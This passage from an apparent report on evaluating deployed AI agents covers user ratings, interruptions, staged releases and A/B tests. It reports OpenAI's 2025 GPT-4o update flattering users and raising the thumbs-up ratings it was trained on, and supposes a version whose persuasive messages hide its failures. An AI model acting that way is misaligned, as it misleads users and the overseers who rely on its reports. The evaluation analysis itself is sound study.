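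A company can check its simulator by pairing some simulated runs with real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method from robotics that combines many simulated runs with a few such pairs. The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real outcomes. By the formula for automated judges, adding simulated runs to 400 real ones would give at most the precision of about 780 real runs if ρ is 0.7, but only 440 if it is 0.3. In SureSim's own test with a low correlation, the simulated runs did not make the estimate more precise.

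To test a new version, each pair must include a real run by that version. Before release, a company can get these runs from employees or paid testers, but their requests may differ from users'. The company could also use pairs from the old version, but the simulator's errors may be different for the new one. For example, a new version that reads small print well would get no benefit from that skill on a copied site that leaves the small print out.

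## What do users' ratings, interruptions and staged releases reveal?

Users of a released agent rate sessions, stop the agent, undo its changes or ask for refunds, and software can count these reactions without anyone reading a screenshot. The counts can quickly reveal that something has changed. If the company that released the agent gives a new version to randomly chosen users, it can also tell whether the version caused the change. But the counts can't show how often the agent fulfills requests, mainly because users don't react to mistakes they haven't noticed.

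### Signals that need no reviewer

| Signal | What it tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Satisfaction right after the session | Few users rate, and they judge only what they noticed |
| Interruption | The user saw something they wanted to change | They may have changed their mind or want to take the next step themselves |
| Correction | A gap between the result and what the user wanted | The request may have left out the detail |
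| Undone action | A change the user did not want | Users can't undo a sent email, and may undo other things outside the agent's view |
| Repeated request | Often a failed first attempt | Weekly jobs look like retries, and users who give up do not retry |
| Refund | A costly mistake that the user noticed | It may come weeks later, or concern a product the agent chose correctly |
| Abandonment | Lost patience or trust | The user may already have the answer |

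In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, users repeated their requests after only about half of the failed turns, even though repeated requests were one of the better signals. The user who booked the Friday dinner might give the agent five stars on the day of the booking, because she learns about the set menu only on Friday evening. By then, she is more likely to complain to the restaurant than to change her rating.

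### Who leaves a rating

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8,000 of 10,000 sessions. Of the satisfied users, 2% leave a rating, and of those whose request failed, 6% do. The company receives 160 positive ratings and 120 negative ones, so only 57% are positive although the agent succeeds 80% of the time. In general, the positive share is

θr₁ / (θr₁ + (1 − θ)r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the response rates after successes and failures. It equals θ only if the two response rates are the same.

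Unnoticed failures, by contrast, raise the share of positive ratings. If half of the 2,000 failures go unnoticed and those users respond like satisfied ones, there are 180 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, or 75% positive. A worse agent can get better ratings if users notice fewer of its failures. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and users overlook 80% of its failures, 84% of its ratings will be positive.

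Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. After each piece of work, the software asked the user for a rating of one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, and the average rating was 4.07 stars. Users wrote more messages in rated sessions, but rated and unrated sessions differed little on the other 14 features they compared, such as the type of task and signs of failure. This suggests that users who gave no rating had similar problems, though the comparison did not measure whether the agent succeeded.

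The team also compared the ratings with whether the agent had pushed code to the project's shared repository. Ratings were somewhat higher when it had, but the correlation was only 0.12. The researchers then read 20 sessions with low ratings and found real faults, such as failed tests and missing software packages. They report no similar reading of highly rated sessions, where failures that users missed would be.

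### Mistakes that users do not notice

Users of a browser agent often miss errors even when the agent shows them what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to find how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed.

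In a second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They recognized wrong answers as wrong in 39% to 65% of trials, depending on how the interface summarized the run. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In a third study, a redesigned interface helped people find errors faster but made little difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A company that introduced such an interface might see its ratings rise without any change in the agent's success rate.

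First-time users can be especially generous. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, had 31 people try Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. Participants often praised the agents even when tasks failed. Operator sometimes froze without an error message, and many users did not realize anything had gone wrong or blamed their own computer. Several thought starting again would be faster than asking for corrections, so a count of corrections would have missed their dissatisfaction.

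Complaints may rise as users learn what to look for. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a kind of failure considered it more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible did. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often do not realize when they have stopped checking an agent's work properly.

Unlike reviewers, users know what they will accept. One Magentic-UI participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, got five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". A reviewer would probably have failed the session. A positive rating from the participant would accurately reflect satisfaction, but it would not show that the list was complete.

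### Anthropic's study of interruptions and approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what a company can learn without having people read sessions. It draws on sessions from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email.

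The customers' data covers many kinds of agents, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions. It saw an agent order a financial trade, for example, but could not tell whether the trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person checked the result afterwards. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. With Claude Code, the company could follow a session from beginning to end.

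A Claude model did the classifying because privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data. It classified 73% of the tool calls as involving a person in some way. In checks on other data, the model sometimes detected human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also relied on automated classifiers, and no researcher read the messages.

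The main findings on Claude Code concern how its users supervise it:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users mostly keep this setting, while experienced users more often let the agent work and step in when they want to redirect it. Part of the difference may arise because people who disliked the agent after ten sessions stopped using it before they became experienced.

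Fewer approvals and more interruptions do not necessarily mean that the agent has got worse. Suppose it attempts a wrong step in 10% of turns, and users always notice. A user who reviews each step refuses the wrong one, which does not count as an interruption, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. If the share of turns on automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the interruption rate doubles from 2% to 4%, even though the agent makes mistakes at the same rate. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. And users may stop approving each step because they trust the agent or because they are tired of clicking.

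Many interruptions had little to do with mistakes. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). But some interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%).

Anthropic also compared interventions with success among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the hoped-for pattern, but Claude also judged success, so the comparison is no substitute for human verdicts.

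Most of this evidence is about coding. Claude Code's users overwhelmingly write software, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the customers' tool calls. Because code is easier to check than a hotel booking, a low interruption rate would be less reassuring for a browser agent.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 400 sessions in which 20 recruited people worked with a browser agent on ten set tasks and ten of their own. Participants intervened to correct errors, to add preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and to deal with difficult menus or tests that keep out bots. Some rarely intervened, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and others took over near the end to finish the task themselves. The interruption rate can therefore change with the mix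 of users.

### Releasing a new version to some users

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If it chooses those users at random and keeps the others on the old version, the release is also an A/B test. The estimated effect of the new version is

average signal with the new version − average signal with the old version

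Both groups send real requests in the same weeks and encounter the same redesigned websites, so the version is the only systematic difference between them. Other differences could affect a comparison of this month with last month, or of volunteers who try the new version with everyone else. Volunteers are likely to be experienced users, who interrupt coding agents more often whatever the version.

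Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair, but it does not make ratings a more accurate measure of success. Suppose both versions succeed in 80% of sessions, but the new one writes more convincing final messages, so users overlook half of its failures. With the response rates from the earlier example, the share of ratings that are positive rises from 57% to 75%. The new version did cause the rise, but the company might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more reliable.

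OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem with a chat model in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o did well in a small A/B test on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings as a reward in training, so the test relied partly on a measure that the model had learned to raise. The company has since said it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

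A staged release also can't protect the first users, because the company can notice a harm only after a user has suffered it. It may also miss the problem at first. Suppose a new version causes severe harm in one session in 1,000, and the company gives it to 5% of users, who account for 450 of its 9,000 weekly sessions. A full release would cause about nine severe harms a week, and the staged release causes about one every two weeks. But the staged release has a 64% chance of causing none in its first week, in which case the company may expand it.

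### Published experiments

A search of research preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned a live product's users to different versions of a browser or desktop agent. Companies may run such tests privately, but they generally disclose little about these products. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published benchmark results, third-party testing or agent-specific safety evaluations for Perplexity's browser agent Comet.

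The closest experiment randomly assigned each new OpenHands conversation to a version of the coding agent. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 8% higher than GPT-5, although GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks. Sessions with GPT-5 also contained 32% fewer user messages, which Chen, Malhotra and colleagues interpret as people giving up earlier. Fewer messages could also mean that the agent needed less correction, but the lower ratings and 16% fewer code pushes favor their interpretation.

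The size of the differences is less certain than the paper suggests. With 150 ratings per version, chance could explain the gap between the two Claude models. The team had a model predict the missing ratings, which narrowed the intervals by about 40% on average. But the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.29 with real ratings, which, by the formula for automated judges, can narrow an interval by only about 4%. One possible explanation for the extra narrowing is that the team trained the model on some of the ratings it later used in the comparison.

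*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a larger experiment with shopping assistants, which work through a chat window and tools instead of a screen. From May to September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to different groups. On 80 of the sites, 20% of visitors got no agent, 40% got one agent, and 40% got a competing agent. The group without an agent let the researchers measure what an agent adds, which they could not do by comparing two versions. But the outcomes they measured were revenue and purchases, so the unrequested $36 of welcome drinks in the restaurant example would count in the agent's favor.

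### Finding out what a signal is worth

A company can measure how well a signal tracks failure by having people judge a random sample of sessions without seeing the signal. Suppose they read 400 sessions, and the signal is that the user repeated the request or undid a change:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Success | 16 | 304 | 320 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

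Two thirds of the sessions with the signal are failures, so they are a good place for engineers to start looking for faults. But 60% of failures don't have the signal. Its correlation with the verdicts is 0.43, so using it to correct the success rate would make the estimate from the 400 readings at most as precise as an uncorrected estimate from about 490.

If users rate only 2.8% of sessions, as in the first example, a random sample of 400 will contain about 11 rated sessions. To study ratings, the company should read extra rated sessions and weight them to account for their higher probability of selection.

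The signal is more useful in a randomized comparison, because nobody has to read the sessions to collect it. If the success rate rises from 80% to 83%, the signal should fall from 12% to about 11% of sessions. Detecting the improvement this way takes about 14,400 sessions per version, compared with 2,600 with human review. With 9,000 sessions a week split evenly between the versions, the test would take a little over three weeks. If only 5% of users had the new version, it would take nearly four months, so putting fewer people at risk also means the company learns more slowly.

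This calculation assumes users react to each version's failures at the same rate. Suppose the signal instead rises from 12% to 14% with the new version. The failure rate may have risen from 20% to about 26%. Or the agent may be failing as often as before but describing its problems more honestly, so users now react to 50% of failures instead of 40%. In that second case, the new version is an improvement. To tell the two cases apart reliably, people would have to read about 840 sessions from each version.
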